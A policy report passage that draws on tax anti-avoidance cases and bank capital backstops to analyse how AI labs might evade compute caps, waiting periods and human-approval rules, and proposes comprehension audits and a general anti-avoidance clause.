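The tax commissioners who first heard the case found no evidence that the director had considered whether £23.7 million was a fair price. They held that "merely going through the motions" was not enough and that a real decision required some minimum of information. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It reasoned that the director had signed the documents without anyone dictating to it, so it must have decided to sign them, and that an ill-informed decision still counted. One judge added that the director might have had every incentive to go along with the plan, but it had the right and the power to refuse.

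### Directors who checked only the law

In *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a scheme to enlarge a property group's tax losses. British law let a company add inflation to an asset's original cost when it calculated a gain, but not when it calculated a loss. Suppose an asset cost £10 million, inflation would add £3 million, and the asset is now worth £6 million. An ordinary sale produces a loss of £4 million. If a Jersey subsidiary buys the asset for £13 million, then becomes resident in Britain before disposing of it, the loss is £7 million. The scheme worked only if the subsidiary was resident in Jersey when it agreed to buy.

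The Jersey directors seem to have been more diligent than Eulalia's. Their first board meeting, in June 2004, ran from 11am to 4pm. They took legal advice in Jersey and Britain, and noticed an inconsistency in the documents. But the First-tier Tribunal found that they had asked only whether the purchases were lawful, and had not discussed whether their companies should pay more for the assets than the assets were worth. The tribunal concluded that the parent company had made that decision and instructed them to carry it out.

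A higher tribunal ruled for the group, partly because the directors had held a long meeting and asked questions, but the Court of Appeal restored the original decision. Simmons & Simmons' *Central management and control and SPVs* (2020) explains that the directors had followed instructions, even though they had checked that the transactions were legal.

| | Wood v Holden | Development Securities |
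|---|---|---|
| Who directed the company | A Dutch bank's trust company | Three Jersey professionals and the group's company secretary |
| Whether the deal made sense for the company | Strong commercial reasons for the resale | No commercial benefit, according to the tribunal |
| What the directors examined | No record of considering the purchase price; advisers recommended the resale | Legality, funding and whether the conditions were met |
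| Evidence of instructions | None | Notes of the meetings refer to the parent's "instruction" |
| Where the company was resident | The Netherlands | Britain |

The tribunal gave little weight to formal minutes saying that the directors had acted "after consideration". It relied more on an administrator's handwritten notes and on what the directors could say about their reasons. It also considered that the Jersey directors had resigned less than six weeks after the companies were set up, and found that the explanation given, "administrative convenience", lacked all credibility. An AI regulator could similarly give less weight to the approval recorded in a lab's system than to the questions the reviewer asked and the time they spent reading.

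The 2020 decision did not overturn Wood v Holden, and it may be a weak precedent. Lord Justice Nugee shared the group's concern that the tribunal had made a "significant departure from the previous case law", according to Ross Martin's *Jersey SPV managed and controlled by UK parent*. The group had also failed to file a respondent's notice, in which the winner of an earlier appeal gives further reasons to uphold that decision. Hughes and Kanczula (2021) argue in *Court of Appeal’s decision in Development Securities plc* that this significantly weakens the judgment as a guide to the legal test.

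Murray argues in *Degree of Influence* that the earlier case, Wood v Holden, was wrongly decided. In 2016, Australia's High Court refused to let a company establish residence abroad through board meetings that were "a charade of documenting decisions made elsewhere by others". The High Court's approach seems better for a rule on AI research, since otherwise a lab could comply just by holding the meeting.

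### Offices, staff and the Unshell directive

Governments have also required companies to show that they do real business where they claim to be based. From 2019, Jersey, Bermuda and several other low-tax jurisdictions, under pressure from the European Union, required companies in certain businesses to have adequate staff, premises and spending there. Jersey's law also requires that boards meet on the island with enough directors physically present, that minutes record strategic decisions, and that directors have the knowledge to do the job.

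These requirements make a paper company more expensive to run, but it can pay to meet most of them. The Jersey directors in Development Securities were experienced professionals who met on the island and kept minutes. They could probably have satisfied most of the tests for board meetings without considering whether the purchases were a good idea.

In December 2021, the European Commission proposed its own rules against shell companies, known as the Unshell directive. Grant Thornton's *EU direct tax newsletter* lists the proposal's three initial tests, or gateways, as passive income, cross-border activities and outsourced management. A company that met all three would have had to show signs of substance, such as its own premises and a qualified local director. Without them, it could have lost tax benefits unless it proved that it was not a shell. The proposal exempted listed companies, insurers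 and pension funds, among others.

EU tax laws need the consent of every member state, and after more than three years the members could not agree. In June 2025 they dropped the proposal and turned to amending the rules that make advisers report suspicious cross-border arrangements, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU tax snippet summer series 4 EU ATAD 3 directive*. The Council of the European Union's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2025) records that the Commission planned to withdraw the proposal formally and might add an exchange of information about shell companies to another directive. The proposal never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well its tests would have worked.

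### Approval without understanding

Proposed limits on AI often refer to human approval or intervention. In 2024, scientists from several countries said at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Amodei has warned of models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A lab could easily comply on paper with a law that required human intervention but not understanding.

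No lab has yet had to comply with such a law, so the expectation that a lab would deliberately rubber-stamp its agents' work is inferred from how companies respond to tax law. But people in the labs already say they rely on work they barely read. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Human approval can involve very little scrutiny. When AI "leads" a task in Anthropic's sense, a person only has to supervise, correct and approve the work. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a training run more stable. The agent rewrites 3,000 lines of code, runs 40 experiments, and returns a one-page summary with a chart. The researcher checks the agent's progress twice, asks for one more experiment at a larger scale, and accepts the change. The researcher has supervised, corrected and approved the work, but may not be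 able to explain any of the code.

Anthropic uses this definition to measure how much of the work AI does, and it is reasonable for that purpose. A legislature would misuse the definition by treating its three verbs as proof of human control.

### A thousand changes a day

Suppose a law requires a person at the example lab to approve every change that agents make to the code or training methods for its next model. The agents propose 1,000 changes a day, and the lab has ten reviewers. Each reviewer has to approve 100 changes a day, which leaves 4.8 minutes for each in an eight-hour day without breaks.

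If a proper review takes half an hour, ten reviewers can approve only 160 changes a day. If they sign without understanding the changes, the lab can use more than six times as many. If the lab's research labour grew in the same proportion, software progress would be about 2.7 times as fast as with proper reviews, according to Greenblatt's formula. This estimate is probably too high, because a lab limited to 160 changes would choose the most valuable ones.

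The lab could instead hire 53 more reviewers to check the changes properly. At $1 million each, they would cost $53 million a year, compared with about $17.5 billion to rent the lab's chips at $2 an hour. So the lab would have little excuse for approving changes only on paper at this volume. But 10,000 changes a day would require 625 reviewers, and research would still have to wait while they read. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

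Under the reasoning in Wood v Holden, a court might well accept a five-minute approval as a human decision, because the reviewer looked at the change and could have refused it. An agent that proposes a change looks more like an adviser than a parent company giving orders. The regulator would have a stronger argument under Development Securities if managers had told reviewers to approve anything that passed the automated tests.

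A more useful test, from a 1996 British tax case, is whether the directors would have refused to do something improper or inadvisable. A regulator could apply it to reviewers by inserting deliberately faulty changes into the queue and counting how many they rejected.

Some evidence suggests that human review is becoming less thorough outside the labs. Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 public code repositories from organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing about 36% as many comments per thousand lines of detectably AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024. Comments on other code had fallen to 46% of the earlier rate, so AI may not be the main cause, though much AI use leaves no trace. The share of other changes that received any human review stayed at about 80%. A rule that counted only reviews would have missed most of the decline in comments.

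### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which outside examiners test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The examiners would work inside the lab for months, with access to its code, documents and plans. They would examine whole contributions, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, each of which might contain hundreds of smaller changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be responsible for all of it, however much of it AI had done.

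The auditors would choose some contributions at random and others because they were important or showed signs of poor review, such as a sudden increase in code with few comments. They would prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The lab would decide who attended, but the auditors could require other contributors to come.

The meeting would resemble an oral examination and last perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They would have to explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it could fail. They would also have to disclose anything they had learned since approving it. At least one person would need to thoroughly understand each important part of the design, code and research process. Nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because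 researchers often don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the examination with a hypothetical team that built a system for ranking training experiments. The team leader explains the design well and says that the system excludes experiments that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where the code does this, the team discovers that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median, so an unfinished experiment could rank first. The team fails the examination, even though colleagues had reviewed every change.

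There are three grades:

- **Pass**: the team understands the work well enough, though the auditors may recommend improvements.
- **Conditional pass**: the team has a gap in a less important area and must fix it by a deadline.
- **Failure**: the team doesn't understand something important. The lab must stop developing the contribution and pause any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work.

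After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. A team could appeal, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. A missed meeting would count as a failure until it was held. The lab could not discipline individuals for poor answers, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they didn't know.

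### How many audits are enough

Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen audits would be needed to find at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of contributions would fail, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. This assumes that failures are independent and that the auditors never miss one. If they missed half, a true failure rate of 25% would appear as 12.5%, and it would take 35 audits to have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure.

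One failure is weak evidence of how common failures are. A single failure in 17 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 29%. Such a failure is a good reason to look more closely, but not to shut down a research division.

### Rehearsed answers, cost and skill

Before an audit, a team could have an AI system teach them about work they had approved without reading. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions would make this harder. Auditors are also supposed to judge what people understood when they approved the work, but proving when someone learned something is difficult. Audits would succeed if the prospect of one made researchers study every change before approving it.

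A lab might assign one person to study each contribution and answer the auditors' questions. The auditors could disregard someone who had played no part in the work, so the lab would give that person a small part. The proposal lets a team pass if somebody understands each important aspect, which is fair for collaborative research but leaves room for this role. The explainer would resemble a professional director in Jersey, except that the explainer would have to understand the work. The lab would therefore have at least one person who could notice a problem, though perhaps nobody with the authority to act on it.

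The audits seem to require a modest amount of staff time. A three-month pilot with 22 audits would need two full-time auditors, working about 1,000 hours in total, and 150 hours from the lab's staff, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. If each contribution contained 200 changes, the audits would cover about 7% of the changes the example lab's agents made in that time.

Finding good auditors would be harder than funding them. They would need to know as much as the specialists they examined, and the labs could probably pay people with that knowledge more to do research. Many outside evaluators also depend on the labs for access or revenue, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits in which the lab does not choose the auditor. They also suggest rotating auditors between teams and having a separate board check the auditors' work.

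As of October, nobody had tried comprehension audits in a frontier lab. The proposed pilot would impose no binding restrictions, and its targets include at least 90% agreement between auditors who grade separately. Regulators already test whether nuclear plant operators and aircraft pilots understand their jobs, but engineers understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand AI models. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, the result would not show whether the staff were well informed or the exam was too easy.

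### Whether to require understanding

A person can understand a piece of research and still be wrong about it. In another of Bodkin and colleagues' invented cases, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test under different conditions and reports only the second result. The reasoning is poor, but the engineer can explain what happened, so the team passes the audit with recommendations. Passing teams in such cases keeps the audit from becoming a general inspection of research quality and gives staff less reason to hide mistakes, but it also means a pass does not show that the work is safe.

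Some researchers would have AI systems review the work instead, since they can read every change and may find errors that people miss. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that AI review is safe enough to replace human understanding. That is a good reason to keep people involved for now. But if AI reviewers became much more reliable than people, a rule requiring human understanding could make labs spend money on a weaker check. A lab could use both human and AI review, and let auditors ask its staff whether they understand how the AI reviewers work and where those reviewers fail.

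The audits would make it much harder to satisfy a human approval requirement with signatures alone. They would slow research when agents worked faster than people could follow, which other measures of automation do not do by themselves. But they would not limit how much capabilities research a lab did. If the example lab hired enough capable people to understand its agents' work, it could pass every audit while using 600,000 chips for capabilities research, four times what its compute cap allows.

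## General rules against avoidance

Legislators can close a loophole only after someone has thought of it, and a lab's lawyers would keep looking for new ones. Tax authorities have the same problem. Since the 1930s, courts and legislatures have responded with general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities disregard an arrangement made mainly to defeat the purpose of other rules, even if no rule describes it.

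### A company that lasted six days

Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. In 1928 she had a chance to sell the Monitor shares at a large profit. If United Mortgage had handed them to her, they would have counted as a dividend, and she would have owed tax on their full value.

American law did not tax shares that an owner received under a "plan of reorganization". The definition of a reorganisation included a company's transfer of assets to another company that its own shareholders controlled. Gregory fitted her sale into that definition:

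- On September 18 she set up the Averill Corporation in Delaware.
- On September 21 United Mortgage transferred its Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory.
- On September 24 she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares and immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Gregory deducted $57,325.45 as the cost of the shares and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The Board of Tax Appeals accepted this because Averill was a real company and the transfers had really happened. The Board thought such a detailed statute left little room to infer anything more.

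In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), the appeal judge Learned Hand reversed the Board's decision. He agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, but reasoned that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress had exempted reorganisations so that businesses could combine or divide, and Averill never did any business. Unlike the tax commissioner, who had treated the transfers as imaginary, Hand accepted that every step was real. He held that the steps together were not what Congress meant by a reorganisation.

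The Supreme Court agreed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Justice Sutherland, writing for the Court, set aside the tax motive and asked whether what Gregory did "was the thing which the statute intended". A regulator who could apply this test to a compute cap would not have to prove that a lab had lied or that its experiments were fake.

### Two loans that cancelled out

W. T. Ramsay, a British farming company, made a taxable gain of £187,977 in its accounting year to May 1973. It then bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. Wilberforce (1981) summarised the scheme's essential features in the leading judgment of the House of Lords.

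Ramsay, a farming company, bought shares in a company called Caithmead for £185,034 and made it two loans of £218,750, each at 11% interest. Ramsay could, once only, raise the rate on one loan and lower the rate on the other by the same amount. A week later it raised one to 22% and cut the other to zero. It sold the 22% loan for £391,481, a gain of £172,731 that it claimed was exempt from tax. Caithmead's obligations under the loans left its shares nearly worthless, and Ramsay sold them for £9,387, making a loss of £175,647 to set against a taxable gain from outside the scheme. The scheme's gain and loss differed by less than £3,000, and a finance house had supplied all the money for the loans.

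Since a 1936 case about the Duke of Westminster, British courts had refused to look behind a genuine document for an underlying substance. Wilberforce kept that principle but held that judges did not have to look at each document "in blinkers". If the parties had planned several steps as a single scheme, a court could apply the tax rules to their combined effect. Together, the steps in Ramsay's scheme produced neither a gain nor a loss.

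Ramsay's lawyers argued that closing gaps in tax law was Parliament's job. Wilberforce replied that avoidance techniques kept improving, and that if the courts did not adapt, either other taxpayers would suffer or Parliament would be overloaded with amendments.

The transactions in Ramsay were circular, which made them easy to disregard. In 1984 the Lords applied the same approach to a sale with lasting effects. ACCA's *Furniss v Dawson* describes how shareholders who had already found a buyer for two family companies first exchanged their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which then sold the family companies to the buyer. The Lords taxed the shareholders as if they had sold directly. Later judges disagreed about how widely this approach applied, and by 2004 the Lords had settled on treating Ramsay as a method of interpretation, in which a court works out the purpose of a tax provision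 and then applies the provision to the facts, viewed realistically.

Gregory's case was about what the statute covered, and Ramsay's was about how much of the scheme the court could consider together. An AI regulator would need the power to decide both. For instance, a lab that split one large model improvement into four small updates would want the regulator to judge each update separately.

### Four enacted rules

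Judges can abandon the practice of reading a law by its purpose, so several legislatures have written it into statute. The last column below shows the lowest chance of success at which a purely calculating firm would try the scheme from the first section, which would save £1 million and cost £50,000 in fees.

| Rule | Main test | Usual penalty, as a share of the tax | Lowest worthwhile chance |
|---|---|---|---|
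| No general rule | None | None | 5% |
| United States, 2010 | Did the deal meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and did it have a substantial non-tax purpose? | 20%, or 40% if undisclosed | 21%, or 32% |
| Canada, amended 2024 | Was a tax benefit one of the main purposes, and did the deal abuse the law? | 25% | 24% |
| Australia, amended 2013 | Was a tax benefit the dominant purpose? | 50% | 37% |
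| United Kingdom, 2013 | Could anyone reasonably regard the deal as a reasonable course of action? | 60% | 41% |

Success includes never being challenged, so even a 60% penalty deters little if inspectors rarely look.

The American provision codified the economic substance doctrine, which courts had developed from Gregory's case. A transaction must pass both parts of the test. Liability for the penalty is strict, so a taxpayer cannot escape it by showing that a respectable adviser approved the plan. But Congress applied the test only where the doctrine is "relevant" to a transaction, and left judges to decide when that is.

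Australia's rule, Part IVA of its income tax law, dates from 1981. In a leading case, a couple named Hart borrowed in 1996 to buy a home and refinance a rental property. They could deduct interest on the rental part of the loan but not on the home part, so they put all their repayments towards the home part and let interest build up on the rental part. In 2004 the High Court unanimously disallowed the extra deductions. The Harts had a good reason to borrow, but the loan's unusual structure made sense only as a way to reduce tax.

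To apply Part IVA, Australia's tax office has to compare a scheme with what the taxpayer would otherwise have done. From about 2010, several companies won by arguing that they would otherwise have dropped the deal, or done something else untaxed, because the ordinary tax bill would have been too high. In 2013 Parliament told courts to ignore the tax cost when considering the alternative. A lab that sent experiments to a partner could similarly argue that it would not otherwise have run them, because the cap would have stopped it.

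The tax office can still lose after the repair. In 2025 the High Court ruled four to three for PepsiCo in a case about a newer tax on diverted profits, which uses the same comparison. The majority found no reasonable alternative that would have produced a tax bill.

Britain's rule is deliberately narrower. An arrangement is abusive only if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions. Under this test, which lawyers call double reasonableness, a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether a reasonable person could disagree. Officials must ask an independent advisory panel for its opinion before they can apply the rule, and courts must take that opinion into account.

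The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, concerned a company that rewarded staff in gold, an arrangement similar to the fine wine bonuses McBarnet described. The panel found it unreasonable, and nearly all its later opinions have also favoured the tax authority. In the rule's first ten years, no court ruled on whether an arrangement was abusive. That may mean the rule deterred the worst schemes, or that officials used it only on easy targets.

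Canada has had a general rule since 1988, and the government won four of the six cases its Supreme Court had decided by 2023. In *Deans Knight*, an investor wanted to use a struggling company's tax losses, which the law cancelled if anyone acquired control. The investor bought only 35% of the votes but obtained most of the equity and a contract that gave it much of the practical power. The court ruled seven to one that this abused the law. But in *Alta Energy* (2021), the court allowed a Luxembourg company with little connection to the country to use a tax treaty to shelter a gain of over C$380 million. The majority reasoned that Canada had known about such companies when it signed the treaty.

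The 2024 amendments made the rule easier for the government to apply. Obtaining a tax benefit now has to be only one of a transaction's main purposes rather than the primary one, and a serious lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse. Parliament also added the penalty and gave officials three more years to reassess a return. The extra time makes sense for complicated tax schemes, but it lengthens an already slow process.

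### How Liberty Global ended

In the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), a general rule succeeded where a specific repair had failed. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, owned most of a Belgian company through its subsidiaries. It planned to sell this stake to its British parent for a gain of $2.4 billion. American tax law let it treat the gain as a deductible foreign dividend, but only up to the Belgian company's accumulated earnings.

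Liberty Global therefore created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper by rearranging shares and debts within the Belgian group. Those earnings would normally have been taxed only if the Belgian company still had an American owner on the last day of its tax year. Because the sale took place on December 28, 2018, the company no longer had an American owner by that day. The plan, called Project Soy, had four steps and took four days.

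In 2019 the Treasury issued a regulation that closed the gap retroactively. Liberty Global sued for a refund of nearly $110 million, and in 2022 a federal court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had issued it without public notice and comment. The government then relied on the economic substance provision and won in 2023. On April 21, 2026, the Tenth Circuit upheld the result by two votes to one.

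Liberty Global argued that each step complied with the tax code and that some steps were ordinary business transactions. The majority considered the four steps together because, it reasoned, advisers could otherwise protect any complicated scheme by adding an ordinary transaction.

Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) points out that the government had an unusually easy case. Liberty Global had admitted that its first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial non-tax purpose. It disputed only whether the doctrine was relevant. A lab would be unlikely to concede so much.

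On August 17 the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. The dissent cited *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), in which the Tax Court required a separate decision on relevance before applying the two-part test. Liberty Global's ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review the case passed in mid-November. No petition is known, though the Court can extend the deadline.

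### About eight years

Governments have won most of the best-known cases under these rules, but slowly:

| Case | Scheme or tax years | Final ruling | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory, United States | 1928 | 1935 | Government |
| Ramsay, Britain | 1973 | 1981 | Government |
| Hart, Australia | 1996 | 2004 | Government |
| Deans Knight, Canada | 2008–09 | 2023 | Government |
| Alta Energy, Canada | 2012–13 | 2021 | Taxpayer |
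| PepsiCo, Australia | 2017–19 | 2025 | Taxpayer |
| Liberty Global, United States | 2018 | 2026, on appeal | Government |

Most disputes settle long before they reach a senior court, but some last much longer. In *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Matheson (2026) ruled in November in a dispute over a $78.5 million tax shelter loss, a case that goes back to the 1999 tax year. The appeal concerned only whether the tax authority had acted in time.

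The number of schemes these rules prevented is much harder to estimate. A general rule usually applies to every taxpayer at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, as there was when Britain's daily averaging rule for banks affected only some repo dealers. Britain also introduced other measures against avoidance at about the same time as its general rule, which makes their effects hard to separate. No known study cleanly isolates the effect of any of the four rules. The case for them rests on the schemes that courts cancelled and on the reasonable guess that advisers were deterred from attempting others.

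### Working on the principle

McBarnet found that firms also look for ways around principles. Advisers read the Ramsay judgment to find out what had made the scheme vulnerable. The judges had remarked that everything was over by lunch and that the deals had no business purpose. Later schemes therefore ran for longer, included contingencies that might interrupt them, and had a business purpose, which the company made sure to record in its minutes. The Lords eventually disregarded such contingencies in a 2004 case, where the parties had inserted a risk only so that they could say the scheme might not go to plan.

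American advisers are responding to the Liberty Global ruling in a similar way. *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* (Federico and Marshall, 2026), an article by two lawyers, appeared within about two weeks. Keeping good records is sensible for an honest company, which may need to prove its business purpose years later, but a company that had no such purpose can also produce good records.

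Principles also tend to turn back into rules. Britain's accounting regulators spent nine years drafting a standard that told companies to report the substance of their transactions. Companies asked how it would apply to particular deals, so the regulators added detailed examples, and some advisers began looking for ways around the examples. Every ruling, and even every failure to challenge a scheme, gives advisers another example to work from.

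Officials may also be reluctant to use a broad power. British law required company accounts to give a "true and fair view", even if that meant departing from a specific rule. The panel that policed accounts said it would use this principle against creative compliance, but McBarnet found that by 2001 it had never done so. A regulator that loses a test case may show every other company how to win one. The threat of using a power can keep companies cautious for a while, but they eventually notice if it is never used.

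An AI regulator should expect labs to do all of this, though the evidence comes from tax and accounting. A lab could also have its agents write a plausible product rationale for every project with almost no effort, so the regulator would have to give more weight to what the lab did with the results.

### Certainty and official discretion

Judge Eid, who dissented in the Liberty Global case, objected that the majority had given the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked. In Eid's view, courts should use the doctrine only where the tax provision depends on economic reality, such as whether a loss is real. Other provisions let taxpayers choose a form purely for tax reasons. For example, a company may fund itself with debt or shares, and choosing the cheaper one is not generally considered abusive.

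Penalties make the uncertainty more serious. According to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*, a trade association for forestry and paper companies argued that firms that rely in good faith on the tax code could face strict penalties without fair notice of the standard. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* says the ruling gives no meaningful guidance on how to apply the doctrine.

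Liberty Global could hardly claim to be surprised. Its plan went through 16 versions, its own staff and advisers described the target as a "mismatch", and its executives knew that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively. Companies that design such schemes have a weak complaint about surprise, but a company that merely chose the cheaper of two ordinary options has a stronger one. Britain's double test protects such a company better, because the company wins if reasonable people could disagree about whether its choice was reasonable.

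Official discretion would worry AI companies more than it worries most taxpayers. A tax authority deals with millions of people and has to treat similar cases alike. An AI regulator would supervise perhaps half a dozen labs, and a government that disliked one of them could declare its arrangements abusive. An independent panel and published reasons would reduce this danger but not remove it, especially if the government chose the panel. A law could also let labs ask for a ruling before they start a project. This would help honest engineers plan, but it would also help a lab learn how close it could come to breaking the rule.

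### What would carry over to AI

The American test would be a bad test to copy. It catches deals that achieve nothing except a tax saving, but most of the moves in this report achieve something real. A partner that runs experiments on 100,000 chips produces discoveries, and an old model becomes more capable when it is trained on a new one's answers. A lab would pass both parts of the test easily, because making better models is its business. The British and Canadian rules are more useful because they let a court compare a real transaction with the purpose of the law.

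The limit's purpose has to be clear enough for a judge to apply. Tax judges start with a quantity that exists whether or not anyone is avoiding tax. In Ramsay, Wilberforce could check that the company was no poorer after its supposed loss, apart from the cost of the scheme. If the purpose is to slow capability growth, a judge would first have to decide how fast capabilities should have grown. A researcher who finds a training method that is twice as efficient speeds up growth without evading anything. Customers' payments also speed it up by buying more chips, and safety research often makes models more capable. If a judge applied the purpose strictly, almost everything a lab does would conflict with it.

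A legislature could avoid this by giving each limit a narrower purpose. A short clause for the example lab's two limits might read:

1. The purpose of the compute cap is to limit the computing power that serves a developer's capabilities research, whoever owns or operates it. The purpose of the waiting period is to keep a new model's abilities out of that research for 90 days.
2. An arrangement is abusive if the facts show that escaping a limit was one of its main purposes, and no reasonable person could regard it as consistent with the purpose of that limit.
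3. The regulator may treat connected steps as one arrangement and apply the limit as if the developer had done the work directly. It must disregard any claim that the developer would otherwise have done no such work.
4. Moving chips to exempt work, or using the permitted computing power more efficiently, is not abusive in itself.
5. The regulator may order a developer to stop an arrangement immediately. The order lapses unless an independent panel confirms it within 30 days, and an appeal does not suspend a confirmed order.

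The drawback of the narrower purposes is that the clause would not apply to a lab that sped up its research without more computing power or a newer model. That seems right, since the legislature chose to restrict only those two things.

### Testing the clause on an old model

In the earlier distillation example, the lab trained its old model on the new model's solutions to research problems and had the improved version by March 15, 76 days before the wait ended. If the law bars only the new model from capabilities research, this complies with its wording.

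Under the clause, the regulator would look at both steps together. The new model's abilities had entered the research through the old model, which is what the waiting period was meant to prevent. The lab had chosen research problems and given the result only to its own researchers, so it would struggle to name another main purpose. If the regulator issued an order on April 1 and the panel confirmed it, the lab would have gained 17 days instead of 76.

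A better-advised lab would give the arrangement a business purpose. It could have the new model write solutions to general programming problems, train the old model on them, and release the improved old model to customers on March 15. Its own researchers would use the same product. Labs already train cheaper models on the answers of more expensive ones, and the lab could produce sales figures to show that customers wanted the improved model. A reasonable person might well regard the release as ordinary business, so the lab would probably win under the double test.

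The specific fix would still work here, because if a student model inherits its teacher's release date, the lab's reason for training it does not matter. A general clause is therefore a poor substitute for fixing a known gap. It is useful against gaps that nobody has found yet, and against known gaps until a specific fix is written.

### When a ruling comes too late

Eight years is about 32 waiting periods of 90 days. A lab that lost its case after that long would already have trained many generations of models, and by many forecasts AI would have automated its own research years earlier.

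Delay is tolerable in tax law because a court can still order the taxpayer to pay, with interest. A regulator could try something similar with a compute cap by deducting the excess from the lab's future allowance. Suppose the example lab had relabelled 50,000 chips for eight years before it lost in court. It would have exceeded its cap by about 3.5 billion H100-equivalent hours, or more than two and a half years of its full allowance. Even if a court made the lab stop all capabilities research for that long, everything it had learned would remain in the lab and in any model trained with the results.

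Since 2014, Britain's tax authority has been able to make users of certain schemes pay disputed tax first and argue afterwards, which removes the reward for delay. The stop order in the draft clause does the same for research. It would need a panel whose members understood the work and could meet at short notice. No existing tax panel has had to handle evidence this technical in 30 days.

The order would also sometimes be wrong. A taxpayer who wins a dispute gets the money back with interest, but a lab that wins after 30 days cannot recover the lost time and may have fallen behind a rival that the regulator left alone. The regulator could reduce the harm by stopping only the disputed use of a model or group of chips and letting the rest of the lab's research continue.

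## Simple limits that do not depend on classification

A general anti-avoidance rule requires a panel or a judge to decide what a lab was really doing. Bank regulators have another defence that requires no such decision. They keep their detailed rule but add a cruder limit on a total, called a backstop, which a bank will eventually reach if it games the detailed rule.

### The leverage ratio and the output floor

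A bank that uses its own models to set risk weights can save capital by rating its assets as safe. The leverage ratio takes no account of those ratings:

leverage ratio = Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure

The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* requires a bank's Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, to be at least 3% of its total exposure. Total exposure is the sum of the bank's assets, derivatives, repo-style lending and commitments such as undrawn credit lines, with very little allowance for how risky each one is.

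The output floor is less crude. Banks may still use their own models, but the floor limits how much capital the models can save:

risk-weighted assets = the higher of the modelled total and 72.5% of the standardised total

Regulators set the risk weights for broad classes of asset in the standardised total, so the floor still depends on classification, but much less on the bank's own judgement. Tier 1 capital must be at least 6% of the resulting risk-weighted total.

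In an example from the Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements*, a bank has risk-weighted assets of 76 under its own models and 140 under the standardised approach. The bank must use 101.5, which is 72.5% of 140, because that is higher than 76. The table treats these figures as billions of dollars and assumes a total exposure of $180 billion. Leaving aside the extra buffers that regulators add, the bank must meet the highest of the three requirements.

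| | 6% of modelled total | 6% of floor | 3% of exposure | Which limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank as described | $4.56 billion | $6.09 billion | $5.40 billion | Output floor |
| It buys $70 billion of government bonds with a zero risk weight | $4.56 billion | $6.09 billion | $7.50 billion | Leverage ratio |
| More cautious models raise the modelled total to $110 billion | $6.60 billion | $6.09 billion | $5.40 billion | The bank's own models |

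The bank in the first row gains nothing by making its models more optimistic. If it cut its modelled total from 76 to 60, it would still have to use 101.5. The floor therefore removes the reward for very low estimates like those German banks produced, but the bank in the third row could still hold less capital by lowering its total from 110 to 101.5.

Banks can also try to shrink their measured exposure. The Basel Committee warns supervisors about banks that arrange trades as an agent instead of a party, swap collateral in ways that keep it out of the measure, or move assets off the balance sheet. It calls this list "by no means exhaustive". The standard still allows quarter-end measurement, the weakness that British regulators fixed with daily averages.

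### Predicting which banks would fail

*Capital ratios as predictors of bank failure* used data on American banks from 1988 to 1993 to test whether banks with low capital ratios fail more often. A simple leverage ratio predicted failure as well as the risk-weighted ratio one or two years ahead, but the risk-weighted ratio was more accurate over longer periods.

In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang (2016) studied 417 American bank failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones. Large banks were more likely to use their own risk models, so this result is consistent with those models understating risk. At the largest banks, risk-weighted ratios rose after the crisis began in 2007 while unweighted ratios kept falling.

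The evidence is weaker for the banks that matter most. Yang counts the largest tenth of banks as large, but hardly any of the largest 100 failed, because the government rescued them. Yang reports that across all banks, an extra percentage point on the leverage ratio reduced the chance of failure more than an extra point on the risk-weighted ratio did (1.4 against 1.1). That comparison unfairly favours the leverage ratio, because a point on it represents about 50% more capital. The surviving banks had $13.5 trillion of assets but $9 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

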